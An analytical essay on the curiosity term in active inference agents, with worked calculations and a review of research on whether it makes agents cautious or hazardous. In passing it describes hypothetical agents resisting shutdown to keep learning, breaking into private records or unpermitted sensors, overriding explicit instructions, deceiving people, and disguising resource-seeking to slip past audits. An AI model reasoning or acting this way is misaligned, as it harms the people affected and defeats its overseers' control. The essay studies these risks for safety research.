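# Built-in curiosity in active inference agents: safety feature or hazard?

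## How an active inference agent chooses what to do

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action. Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it in neuroscience to explain how brains cope with an uncertain world, and engineers have since used it to build artificial agents. An active inference agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and revises its beliefs based on what it senses. To decide what to do, it gives each available course of action a score, called the expected free energy, and favours the one with the lowest score.

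The score is lower when the agent expects to reach outcomes it prefers or to learn something. This makes curiosity part of the agent's design. It will give up some of what it prefers in order to find out more about the world, even when it has no plan for using what it finds. Reinforcement learning, the more common way to train an agent, starts from reward alone, and researchers who want a curious agent usually add a bonus for exploring.

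Researchers disagree about what built-in curiosity would do in a capable agent. Some expect it to make the agent cautious, because an agent that wants to reduce its uncertainty will check before it acts and keep correcting its own mistakes. Others see a hazard. Alignment theorists already expect agents with very different goals to seek information and resources as means to those goals, and a curiosity term would make information an end in itself, which the agent could pursue by experimenting on the world. Still others think the term matters little, since any capable planner gathers information when it is useful. Much of the disagreement is about what an agent does when an informative action is also harmful, which can be calculated from the formula for the score once someone has assigned numbers to the preferences.

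### The agent's model and its preferences

In active inference, a hidden state is a fact about the world that the agent cannot sense directly. An observation is what reaches the agent's sensors, and it depends on the hidden state. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a heat source, whose temperature is the hidden state and whose warmth on the sensor is the observation. A belief, in this literature, is a probability distribution over hidden states. The word does not imply conviction or consciousness, so an agent that gives two possibilities a probability of one half each has a belief.

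A generative model connects the states with the observations. In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) describe the model as consisting of how likely each state is at the start, how each action changes the state, and how likely each observation is in each state. The agent uses these probabilities to predict the states and observations that would follow from an action. It also uses them to update its belief by Bayes' rule after a real observation. It multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

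Suppose an agent controls a valve that is safe to open with probability 0.5. It can ask a supervisor, who is right 90% of the time. If the supervisor answers "safe", the agent multiplies 0.5 by 0.9 for the safe state and 0.5 by 0.1 for the unsafe one. It then rescales the results, 0.45 and 0.05, to 0.9 and 0.1.

Active inference also represents the agent's preferences as a probability distribution, this one over observations, and gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, in which the agent expects good outcomes and acts to bring them about. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference distribution separate from the generative model, which makes it easier to see that the agent can want one thing and predict another.

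A designer can convert between preferences and ordinary rewards. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) treats reward as the logarithm of an observation's probability under the preferences. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) does the reverse and builds the preference distribution by exponentiating a reward. If the reward for harm at the valve is 5 lower than the reward for an uneventful outcome, the preference distribution makes harm about 148 (e⁵) times less probable than that outcome.

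### Expected free energy

For a policy π, which in this literature means a sequence of actions, the expected free energy is

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π))]

Here o is a future observation, s is a future hidden state, and C(o) is the probability of o under the preference distribution. q(s|π) is the agent's prediction of the state if it follows policy π, and q(s|o,π) is the belief it would hold after then observing o. E is an average over the observations the agent expects under the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of each state's updated probability to its predicted probability, averaged over states using the updated probabilities as weights.

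The first average, E[ln C(o)], is the pragmatic value of the policy, and it is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second average is the epistemic value, or curiosity term. It is zero when no observation could change the agent's belief, and it increases with the amount of change the agent expects. The unit is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss yields 0.69 nats. Both averages carry a minus sign, so a low score means a good policy. In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) presented this split as a solution to the problem of when to explore and when to exploit. On their account, the agent seeks information until there is none left to gain, then chooses by its preferences alone.

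Researchers still dispute whether the curiosity term follows from a deeper principle or is added by choice, but the calculation is the same either way. Wei notes that proponents like the formula for putting both values in the "same currency". If one policy yields one more nat of information than another but scores one nat lower on log preference, the two tie. How much the curiosity term matters therefore depends on how large the designer has made the preferences. Some designs also multiply the epistemic value by a curiosity weight, β, which the standard formula sets to 1.

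A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, making each policy's probability proportional to e raised to the power −γG. The higher the precision γ, the more strongly the agent favours the best policy. In Da Costa and colleagues' scheme, the agent then takes the most probable action, whereas in van Oostrum and colleagues' scheme it samples a policy from these probabilities, so it could choose a bad one.

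Curiosity affects an agent's choice only when the available actions differ in how much information they yield. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives the example of an agent on a line whose sensor measures its position with some noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, staying put and moving two units yield equal information, so the curiosity term cancels and the agent chooses by its preferences alone. If the noise grows with distance from the origin, staying yields 0.55 nats and moving yields 0.17, so the curiosity term favors staying. The objective is the same in both cases, and only the agent's model of its sensor differs.

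### The valve

The agent at the valve has three options and looks one step ahead. Opening the valve reveals its state for certain, a gain of 0.69 nats. It also does harm half the time, with a penalty of 5, so the expected penalty is 2.5. Asking the supervisor carries a penalty of 0.1 for the interruption. Either answer moves the agent's belief from 0.5 for each state to 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, a divergence of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. Waiting has no penalty and reveals nothing.

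| Action | Expected cost | Information gain (nats) | Score with curiosity | Score without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 2.5 | 0.69 | 1.81 | 2.5 |
| Ask the supervisor | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.27 | 0.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the curiosity term, asking has the lowest score and the agent asks. Without it, the answer has no worth in itself, asking is a small expense with no return, and the agent waits. (An agent that planned further ahead might ask for another reason, namely that the answer could improve a later decision.)

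Curiosity helps in this instance, but the term takes 0.69 off the score for opening the valve and only 0.37 off the score for asking, so it helps the dangerous action more than the careful one. The agent asks because its preferences weigh heavily against harm. The same effect shows up if the agent draws its action at random from the softmax with a precision of 1. Curiosity then raises the probability of asking from 46% to 53% and the probability of opening the valve from 4% to 7%. With a precision of 16, the curious agent asks about 99% of the time and practically never opens the valve.

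### Risk and ambiguity

A second arrangement of the same score is just as common in the literature, and it gives a rather different impression of the agent. The step from one to the other needs only Bayes' rule, by which the ratio of updated to predicted belief in a state, q(s|o,π)/q(s|π), equals p(o|s)/q(o|π). In this second ratio, p(o|s) is the probability of the observation when the state is known, and q(o|π) is its probability under the policy when the state is not known. The information gain is the average logarithm of the ratio, so one can write it as E[ln p(o|s)] − E[ln q(o|π)]. Putting this into the formula for G and collecting terms gives

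G(π) = KL(q(o|π) ‖ C(o)) + E[H(p(o|s))]

where H is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution measured in nats. The first term is the risk, the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The second is the ambiguity, the noise that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the state. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the reduction of ambiguity by someone who switches on a light in a dark room.

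An agent that minimises risk and ambiguity sounds prudent, and one that maximises information gain sounds restless. When the preferences concern observations, as they do here, the two descriptions fit the same agent and rank every action identically, so neither wording is evidence about how it will behave. (Some authors state preferences over hidden states instead. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, treat the result as a distinct cost function built around the same criteria.)

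Ambiguity is only one part of the agent's curiosity. Wei writes information gain, the curiosity term, as the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. The entropy is part of the risk term, where it rewards outcomes the agent cannot yet predict. In the valve example, opening the valve has zero ambiguity because the outcome follows from the state without noise, while asking the supervisor has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats because the supervisor is sometimes wrong. An agent that minimised ambiguity alone would therefore open the valve rather than ask.

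The risk term reverses that order. It is 1.807 for opening and −0.593 for asking, and adding the ambiguities gives 1.81 and −0.27, as before. A true divergence cannot be negative. The risk for asking is negative only because the example leaves out the constant that makes the preference probabilities sum to one. Including that constant would raise all three scores by the same amount.

### Novelty

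At the valve the agent was unsure of one fact about the present. It knew that the supervisor was right 90% of the time, and it knew what opening an unsafe valve would do. A real agent has to learn such things, and the full form of expected free energy rewards it for learning them. The extra term is

−E[KL(q(θ|o,s,π) ‖ q(θ))]

where θ stands for the parameters of the generative model, that is, the probabilities that link states to observations and actions to their effects. This is the novelty of a policy. Da Costa and colleagues reserve the word salience for expected information about states, and count salience and novelty together as the epistemic value. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) divides novelty further, into information about how states produce observations and information about how actions change states. At the valve the first would include the reliability of supervisors,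 and the second would include what happens to the plant when someone opens the valve.

The novelty term shrinks as the agent gains experience. In the learning scheme that van Oostrum and colleagues describe, the agent keeps a count for each outcome, adds to it with each observation, and uses the proportions as its probability estimates. If a lever has two possible effects and the agent starts with one count on each, it treats every probability of the first effect between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and it expects to gain 0.19 nats of information about that probability from a single pull. Once it has ten counts on each, it expects to gain 0.02 nats from the next pull. The novelty term therefore favors levers the agent has not tried over familiar ones.

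Novelty resolves uncertainty about "what would happen if I did that", a phrase Da Costa and colleagues borrow to describe it. An agent can often learn the present state of the world by looking or asking, but it is harder to learn what an untried action does without trying it. The novelty term therefore gives an agent more reason to experiment than salience does.

### Curious and incurious agents in a maze

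The standard demonstration of the curiosity term is a T-shaped maze. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) uses it to compare three simulated mice. Each mouse starts in the centre and may move twice. The cheese is in either the left or the right arm, and the mouse considers them equally likely. A mouse that enters one of these arms cannot leave it. A cue in the lower arm shows where the cheese is. The preferences, as log probabilities before normalisation, are 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for choosing the wrong arm and 0 for everything else.

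One mouse maximised expected utility, another maximised information gain, and a third minimised expected free energy, which combines the two. Each ran through 50 trials:

- The expected free energy mouse went to the cue and then to the cheese, on every trial.
- The information gain mouse also went to the cue, and then stayed there or went back to the centre. With nothing left to learn, it had no reason to fetch the cheese.
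- The utility mouse was indifferent between visiting the cue and staying in the centre, and did each about half the time. When it happened to have seen the cue it went to the correct arm, and otherwise it might go left, right or down.

The simulation shows what each term contributes, but it was an easy test for curiosity. Choosing an arm blindly has an expected utility of zero (half of 6 minus half of 6), the same as standing still or visiting the cue, so any reward for information decides the choice. The mice also chose among ten fixed two-move plans, such as "cue, then left arm". No such plan could make the second move depend on what the cue showed, so in the utility mouse's calculation, visiting the cue could not raise expected utility.

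Sajid and colleagues also prevented the mice from learning between trials. The cheese was in the same arm in 46 of the 50 trials. The published scoring gave 5 points for taking the route through the cue, 10 for going directly to the cheese, and −10 for going directly to the wrong arm. A mouse that always went directly to the usual arm would have earned about 420 points, against about 250 for one that always checked the cue first. Checking therefore made sense only for an agent that could not remember earlier trials. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* describes a version of the task where learning carries over, and in that version the agent stops visiting the cue after enough trials.

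When the agent's preferences are weaker, curiosity can also lead it to gamble rather than do nothing. Van Oostrum and colleagues worked through the maze with preference weights of 3 for reward, 2 for no reward and 1 for loss. With these weights, choosing an arm blindly is slightly worse than staying in the centre, with an average log preference of 0.55 against 0.69. Yet for its first move, their agent gives the cue a probability of 30%, each of the two risky arms 27%, and the centre only 15%. Entering an arm reveals where the reward is, and the value of that information outweighs the expected loss.

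In a newer experiment, reported in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built a maze with a safe refuge that gives a reward of 0.33 and a goal that gives a reward of 1. Ending in the wrong place can bring a penalty of 1. The goal is in one of two positions. A cue reveals which, but visiting it uses up a turn and then moves the agent to a random spot. Each agent ran for 100 episodes.

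| Agent | Visited the cue | Reached the goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Preferences, corrected for over-optimism about chance events | 0% | 44% | −0.12 |
| Preferences and curiosity | 100% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Preferences and curiosity, later moves fixed in advance | 100% | 1% | −0.06 |

The first three agents used the same planning method and differed only in their objective, so comparing them isolates the curiosity term more cleanly than the T-maze does. But the second agent may be a poor example of planning without curiosity. Its plans let later moves depend on the goal's location whether or not it had visited the cue, so it planned as though it would know the location anyway and had little reason to visit the cue.

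The agent with preferences alone went to the refuge in every episode, which would suit anyone who cared more about avoiding losses than about reaching the goal. The agent in the last row had the same curiosity as the successful one, but it could not make its later moves depend on what it found. It collected the information every time, which used up a turn and led to a random relocation, and it ended up with less on average than the agent without curiosity.

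## The case that curiosity makes an agent cautious and self-correcting

In the maze experiments, the curious agents checked the cue before they chose an arm. Some researchers expect the same habit to make capable agents safer. An agent that penalizes its own uncertainty when scoring actions has a reason to find out what people want before it acts on a guess, and to notice when its model of the world is wrong. A designer would not have to add this as a safeguard, since it comes from the same score the agent uses to choose all its actions.

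*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Structure learning means working out which hidden causes exist and how they affect one another, as well as what state they are in. The paper proposes that an agent learn a model of the world that includes people and their preferences, and then act on those preferences. It presents this as a way of thinking about alignment and doesn't offer a design that is ready to build. The agents would have to represent other agents whose models differ from their own, a capability that the paper says "remains to be developed".

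### Finding out before acting

The argument for caution starts from how expected free energy is split into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes, and it rises steeply when the agent predicts an outcome that has almost no probability under its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues call this term mode-seeking, meaning that the agent stays near the peaks of its preferred distribution and avoids its low-probability regions.

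Suppose an assistant can write a report in the ordinary way, or try a shortcut that produces a better report 90% of the time and otherwise wipes the records. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.7 to the better report, about 0.3 to the ordinary report, and 0.000001 to losing the records. The ordinary way has a risk of 1.20 nats. The shortcut has a risk of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.000001), or 1.38 nats, so the assistant writes the report the ordinary way.

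The caution in this example comes from the preferences, and it depends heavily on the designer's choice of one in a million. If the designer had written one in 100,000, the risk of the shortcut would be 1.15 and the assistant would take it. An agent that looked only at its average negative log preference would still refuse, because that average would be 1.47 for the shortcut and only 1.20 for the ordinary report. Despite its name, the risk term is slightly more tolerant of gambles than this average alone, because it subtracts the entropy of the predicted outcomes.

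An agent can judge risk only if it knows what situation it is in, so it also needs to reduce ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues argue that in an unfamiliar environment, reducing ambiguity takes priority at first, and the agent explores until it knows enough to minimise risk effectively. Their example is an AI assistant that asks clarifying questions about a request before carrying it out.

The valve example shows how this could work with the version of the score that includes information gain. Suppose the agent can keep asking supervisors, each of whom is right 90% of the time independently of the others, at a penalty of 0.1 per question. It looks one step ahead and takes the option with the lowest score. The first answer has an expected information gain of 0.37 nats. If that answer is "safe", a second has an expected gain of 0.15 nats, which still exceeds the penalty. If the second agrees,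 the expected gain from a third is only 0.02 nats, so the agent stops asking and opens the valve, which by then has a 1.2% probability of being unsafe. If the first two answers are both "unsafe", it leaves the valve alone. If they conflict, it returns to its starting belief and asks again. The agent opens an unsafe valve in about 0.6% of runs, compared with 50% for an agent that opens the valve without asking.

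This is an attractive result for people who see curiosity as a safety feature. Nobody gave the agent a rule about consulting supervisors or a number of answers to wait for. It asks while the answers are informative enough to justify the interruption, and it demands more evidence when the evidence conflicts. (Its reason for finally opening the valve is less reassuring. An open valve brings no reward in this example, so the agent accepts an expected penalty of 0.06 for the 0.07 nats that the outcome would still reveal.)

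The formula that Da Costa and colleagues write down is a different one, because it places the preferences on the state of the world and not on observations:

G(π) = KL(q(s|π) ‖ C(s)) + E[H(p(o|s))]

They note that this score is never lower than the one built from expected utility and information gain, and so call it a conservative bound. But a bound may rank actions in a different order. Suppose the agent at the valve dislikes harm and interruptions but has no preference about the valve's condition itself. Its uncertainty about the valve adds the same amount to every option's score, so the options differ only in expected cost plus ambiguity. That sum is 2.5 for opening, 0.425 for asking (0.1 for the interruption and 0.325 for the supervisor's errors) and 0 for waiting.

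So this agent waits. Waiting teaches it nothing, but an observation that is always blank has no noise and therefore no ambiguity. If the agent instead saw a broken gauge that showed "safe" or "unsafe" at random while it waited, waiting would have an ambiguity of 0.69 nats and the agent would ask. An agent that seeks information gain would therefore ask clarifying questions more reliably than one that uses the paper's formula, unless the second agent plans far enough ahead to see that an answer would improve a later decision.

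### Curiosity about other minds

People's beliefs and wishes are also hidden states, and an agent can model them. Da Costa and colleagues describe such an agent as empathetic and expect it to be "naturally curious about and cautious with other agents". It might ask how someone is, what they are planning or how they see the situation. It could also learn by watching people, assuming that they act to minimise their own expected free energy and working backwards from their actions to the model that would produce them. Researchers in computational psychiatry already do something similar when they look for the model that best explains a patient's choices.

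An empathetic agent could then estimate whether a person is coming to harm, which the paper defines as

harm = −ln P(d)

where d is the data available to the person and P(d) is the probability that the person's own generative model gives to it. Well-being is the same quantity with the opposite sign. An experience with a probability of 0.5 under someone's model involves 0.69 nats of harm, and one with a probability of 0.01 involves 4.6. It sounds odd to equate harm with surprise, but in active inference a model of the world also contains how things ought to go. Injury is improbable under a healthy person's model in this sense, even if the person saw it coming. Da Costa and colleagues describe the definition as fairly well established in the active inference literature, and add that equations using it reproduce known behaviour of biological collectives under harm.

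The definition works poorly for people who have learned to expect the worst. If a prisoner expects a bad day with probability 0.9 and a good day with probability 0.1, a good day counts as 2.3 nats of harm and a bad day as 0.1. An agent could avoid this conclusion by separating what people want from what they predict, but it would need some other way to tell the two apart. Da Costa and colleagues raise a related problem with their own account, in which being aligned with someone means conforming to that person's model of the world, because a rock lying still does that without helping.

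To make the idea more specific, they turn to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Their sketch begins with an empathetic agent and removes every external variable from its score except the harm, h, of one person:

G(a) = KL(q(h|a) ‖ C(h)) + E[H(p(o|h))]

Here a is the agent's action, q(h|a) is the harm the agent predicts from that action, and C(h) is a preferred distribution that makes low harm more probable than high harm. The paper suggests a distribution that falls off exponentially. If C(h) fell by a factor of e for each nat of harm, every extra nat of expected harm would add 1 to the action's expected cost. The second term is meant to make the agent find out how the person is doing.

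This design narrows the agent's curiosity considerably. The agent would have to model much of the world to predict harm to a person, but the score would reward it only for resolving ambiguity about that harm and for keeping it low. However, an agent can also learn about a person's well-being by experimenting on them, and whether the preference for low harm would prevent that depends on how strong the preference is.

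An agent that protected only one person would plan only as far ahead as that person does, so it might not guard against an event the person could not foresee. According to the paper, this problem should ease when the agent protects several people, because it would then plan as far ahead as the most far-sighted of them. It would also need joint preferences about harm to all of them. One option is to treat each person equally and independently, but the paper treats the choice as an ethical and societal question outside its scope.

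Asimov's other two laws tell a robot to obey human orders and to protect its own existence. Da Costa and colleagues do not build these in, because they expect the agent to learn them from the first. Disobeying people would harm them, in the sense of surprising them, so the agent would learn to obey. It can't prevent harm if it no longer exists, so it might learn to preserve itself. Alignment theorists use almost the same reasoning to explain why agents with very different goals would resist being switched off. Da Costa and colleagues welcome self-protection, provided it never conflicts with the first two laws.

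The agent's obedience also has an exception, because it would do what it estimated to be best for people even if they had explicitly told it not to. The paper therefore suggests limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough. That limit would have to come from outside the agent. Curiosity may help the agent reach the required understanding, but that doesn't establish that it would keep deferring to people afterwards.

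Understanding people also does not make an agent benevolent, as Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge. A competitor or adversary could use a detailed model of someone to manipulate or deceive them, and even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good, as in a white lie. The curiosity term scores a nat of information about a user's wishes the same whether the agent then serves the user or exploits them.

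### Self-correction in a network of language models

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025), Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, applies active inference to language models. Wen proposes a hierarchy of agents that keep their beliefs, predictions and preferences in ordinary sentences so that people can read them. Higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones, with human values at the top.

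Wen contrasts active inference with reinforcement learning, in which an agent that maximises an imperfect reward may exploit the reward's flaws or explore unsafely. Active inference agents explore where they expect to gain information, which he distinguishes from seeking novelty for its own sake. He says this gives them "inherent self-verification and self-correction". The agent compares its predictions with what it observes, and when the evidence for its model is weak, it prioritises actions with high epistemic value. For example, if two of its tools give conflicting results for an image, it repeats the measurement or uses another tool, then resumes its task once the observations agree.

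As a further check, the agent reasons in words through two mathematically equivalent formulas for free energy until both lead to the same conclusion. This might well catch slips in a language model's reasoning, but it would not catch a false belief, because both formulas would give the same wrong answer when applied to the same mistaken model.

Gathering more observations is a better remedy, but the agent uses its own model to decide which observations are worth gathering. Suppose the supervisors at the valve are right only 60% of the time, but the agent is certain they are right 90% of the time. It still opens the valve after two agreeing answers of "safe", believing the chance of harm is 1.2%. The real chance is 31%. Over many runs, the agent opens an unsafe valve 15% of the time, instead of the 0.6% expected if the supervisors were right 90% of the time. Because the agent never questions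 the 90% figure, it keeps asking the supervisors without learning that they are unreliable.

An agent with some initial doubt about the supervisors would do better, because the novelty term would reward it for learning how reliable they are, and it could then discover the mistake. Curiosity therefore makes an agent self-correcting only on matters where its model leaves room for doubt. If the agent is certain and wrong, it expects to learn nothing by checking, so the curiosity term gives it no reason to check.

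Wen expects his agents to develop the drives that worry alignment theorists despite their curiosity. He predicts that instrumental convergence will appear as the system evolves, without anyone programming it, because some strategies help an agent to minimise free energy whatever its task. His agents would store frequent observations, form coalitions to share knowledge, and ration their computation to gain the most information from it. They would also try to preserve their own stability and build reputations with which to bargain for resources. Curiosity contributes directly to the interest in computation, because an agent that values information in itself has a use for computing power even when its other preferences are satisfied.

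Wen relies on the structure around the agents to contain them. They must express any instrumental goal in plain language, as an extension of their core preferences. People can audit how each agent has used resources and how well it has predicted events, and errors in a lower agent cannot spread without approval from a higher level. He also wants researchers to watch how specialist agents negotiate over resources and what obsolete agents do to avoid replacement.

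These measures work only if what an agent writes matches what it does. Wen warns that models trained on written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, may learn to produce safe-sounding text unconnected to their behaviour. He also lists as an open problem in his own framework the assumption that natural language makes a system transparent. An agent that had learned to describe an attempt to get more computing power as routine housekeeping would pass the first check.

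Wen proposes to test the framework on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, with added measures of how agents respond to human feedback mid-task and how far they drift from their original constraints. He reports no results and calls his predictions hypothetical. Da Costa and colleagues report no test of their safety proposals either. They cite AXIOM, an active inference system that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps, as a sign that parts of their programme are practical, but that result concerns how quickly such agents learn and has little bearing on how carefully they would treat people.

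### Curiosity as a condition of intelligence

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) make a broader claim for curiosity in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper from VERSES, a company that develops active inference systems. They call curiosity an "existential imperative". They argue that anything that persists as a distinct thing has to predict and control the conditions at its boundary, so one can describe it as gathering evidence for a model of its world. If it chooses actions by the evidence it expects them to provide, the quantity that guides its choice is expected free energy, which includes a curiosity term. They conclude that being intelligent partly means being curious and balancing curiosity optimally against preferences.

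If they are right, a designer who wants a capable agent cannot leave curiosity out and must instead decide how to direct it. The white paper describes two expected benefits. First, an agent that represents its uncertainty explicitly can show how confident it is and act to reduce that uncertainty, whereas systems without this feature struggle to assign confidence to their predictions. Second, Friston and colleagues write that a "truly intelligent" generative AI would become curious about people, want to know what they were likely to choose, and ask them questions on its own initiative.

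They imagine people and machines pooling what they know. Someone alone in a dark room needs many touches to work out that there is an elephant in it. Six people who tell each other what they feel will work it out sooner, as long as they share concepts such as "trunk" and "leg". The authors argue that such a network must protect people's individuality, for its own good as well as theirs, because each person knows something that nobody else does.

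This gives a curious system a reason to value people as sources of information, which is weaker than a reason to care about their wellbeing. Friston and colleagues recognise that networks of agents could settle into bad equilibria, including some that resemble predator-prey relationships, and a predator has good reason to learn about its prey. They also discuss bias and the abuse of power, and conclude that regulation, social policy and ethical norms will have to accompany technical measures.

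Elon Musk made a simpler argument of this kind when he launched his company xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that a maximally curious AI would probably be the safest, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. A curious superintelligence might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, lose interest once it had learned enough, or dissect a few thousand people and study simulations from then on. He also doubted that developers could instil the kind of curiosity they intended, since training rewards behaviour that looks curious and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Musk still named truth-seeking and curiosity as the key to alignment in an October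 2026 interview, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). In August he had told employees that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, according to Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026). If humans could not control the AI, their safety would depend on how interesting it continued to find them. By contrast, the active inference proposals weigh curiosity against preferences, so a strong enough preference against harm would rule out the dissections. Alexander's objections apply to them when that preference is too weak or the agent has learned the wrong one.

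## The case that curiosity adds a drive to explore, experiment and acquire

An agent's preferences restrain it only from the harms its designer specified. The agent at the valve has two penalties in total, 5 for harm and 0.1 for interrupting a supervisor. Suppose it could also read the plant's personnel files, and its model included facts about the staff. Anything it expected to learn from the files would then improve its score, even though the files have nothing to do with the valve.

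In this sense the curiosity term gives the agent a second final goal, which it pursues for its own sake alongside its assigned task. The effect is clearest once the task is done. If every available action satisfies the preferences equally well, pragmatic value cancels out and the actions differ only in the information they yield. An agent without the term would have no reason to choose one action over another, whereas an agent with the term and a precision of 16 is about 360 times as likely to take an action that yields 0.37 nats as to do nothing.

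Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, sees the same danger in curiosity drives generally. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), he argues that an AI motivated to satisfy its own curiosity may do so at the expense of things people care about far more. His example is an AI so interested in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate them.

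Byrnes nevertheless argues in *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), an earlier part of the same series, that an AI that starts out knowing nothing would probably never become capable without such a drive. Once the AI knows a good deal, it can seek information because experience has shown that this works, and developers can probably switch the drive off. He thinks switching it off would eventually improve the AI's performance. But it is hard to know when to do so, and developers might have to find out by trial and error on systems that could be trying to deceive them.

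A curiosity drive also isn't aimed at any particular subject. Byrnes imagines an AI that ignores people and spends eternity finding patterns in the shapes of clouds or in Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. Such an AI would be useless but fairly harmless. Whether a curious AI ends up like this or builds the supercomputers depends partly on whether it can study its subject with the resources it already has.

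Byrnes's remedy is awkward for active inference because the curiosity term is a permanent part of the score. A designer can set its weight to zero, but the agent then no longer minimises expected free energy in its standard form.

### What the term could favour

The simplest case is a drive to acquire better sensors. Suppose the agent at the valve could gain access to a pressure sensor that is right 99% of the time. A reading would yield 0.64 nats of information, against 0.37 for a supervisor's answer, so the agent would accept an extra penalty of up to 0.27 to use the sensor. This holds only while the agent is unsure about the valve, because a second sensor adds almost nothing once the first has removed most of the uncertainty. The agent's model must also represent the new sensor as more informative than what it already has. Even then, the agent's preferences may outweigh its curiosity.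 When Corva placed a cue off the route that an agent's preferences favoured, the curiosity term favoured going to the cue by 1.72 nats, but the preferences counted against it by 4.49.

Curiosity favours experiments over observation when the agent does not know what causes what. Suppose pressure and temperature in the plant are each high half the time, and agree 90% of the time. The agent thinks pressure is as likely to drive temperature as the reverse. Both explanations predict the same readings, so the agent can't learn which is right by watching the gauges. If it forces the pressure up, the first explanation predicts a high temperature with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, so one trial yields an expected 0.10 nats of information about which is right.

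The agent would run that trial only if its model contained both explanations and it had no better source of information. Asking an engineer who is right about such things 90% of the time would provide 0.37 nats of information, so an agent that could easily ask would do so before running the trial.

Private data are informative because the agent has not seen them and often cannot predict them, and the information adds up across records. Suppose 1% of people have a certain illness, and the agent's model includes the health of 1,000 people whose cases are independent. A single medical record yields 0.056 nats on average, and the whole database yields 56. A penalty of 5 nats for breaking into the database would not stop the agent, but a penalty of 0.06 nats per record would. An agent that modeled only valves would gain no information from the records and would leave them alone, whatever its preferences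 about privacy.

An interest in computing power is harder to derive from the formula. Expected free energy counts information from observations and assumes the agent updates its beliefs perfectly. Such an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including every digit of π, so calculation yields zero nats. Byrnes's example therefore needs an agent that treats the results of its own calculations as uncertain, as a real machine would have to. If it gives each of the ten digits the same probability, every new digit yields 2.3 nats, more than three times as much as learning the state of the valve. An agent might also want computing power to process more data, but only if its model included its own limits and predicted that more computing would improve its beliefs.

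Finally, an agent learns nothing after it is shut down, so curiosity can give it a reason to avoid shutdown. If it expects to gain 0.37 nats a day and plans 30 days ahead, it would lose 11 nats by being shut down tonight, which is more than twice the penalty for harm. This applies only if the agent's model includes a state in which it is off and observes nothing. The simulated mice in the T-maze had no such state in their models and planned only two moves ahead. A designer could also give the agent a preference for complying with a shutdown, but that preference would have to outweigh the 11 nats.

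### Planning further ahead

The value of staying in operation depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Roman Leventov, who has tried to interest alignment researchers in active inference, bases a more general argument on this planning horizon. He claims that minimising expected free energy is a formal description of instrumental convergence, the tendency Wen predicts in his own agents.

Active inference does not specify the period over which an agent should minimise its expected free energy. Leventov's intuition is that it should be the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI could be indefinite. The total over an endless future is infinite, but he argues that the agent can still make progress by learning to plan accurately further ahead and to carry out its plans. He equates this with alignment theorists' expectation that almost any agent will want these abilities. He also worries that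 a capable agent could come to see itself as a minimiser of free energy, perhaps by reading about active inference, and put that self-image above the preferences its designers gave it.

The argument doesn't show that an endless horizon would give an agent a drive to plan further. If two policies both have infinite scores, the formula cannot rank them, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the one that improves its planning. A designer can avoid infinities by setting a finite horizon, but an agent that plans three steps ahead gives no weight to the fourth, so it has no reason to start planning for it. Discounting would give every later step some weight, but the agent would still need a model of its own planning to see that better planning would help.

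A long finite horizon makes acquiring a better sensor more attractive when the penalty applies once and the benefit repeats. The 99% sensor yields 0.27 nats more per reading than a supervisor's answer. An agent with one valve to check would not accept a penalty of 5 to obtain it. With 19 valves to check, the extra information comes to 5.1 nats, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent would cause one certain harm in order to see better afterwards. If the agent instead incurs a penalty of 0.3 for every reading from a sensor it has no permission to use, the total penalty grows faster than the benefit, and the sensor is not worth having at any horizon.

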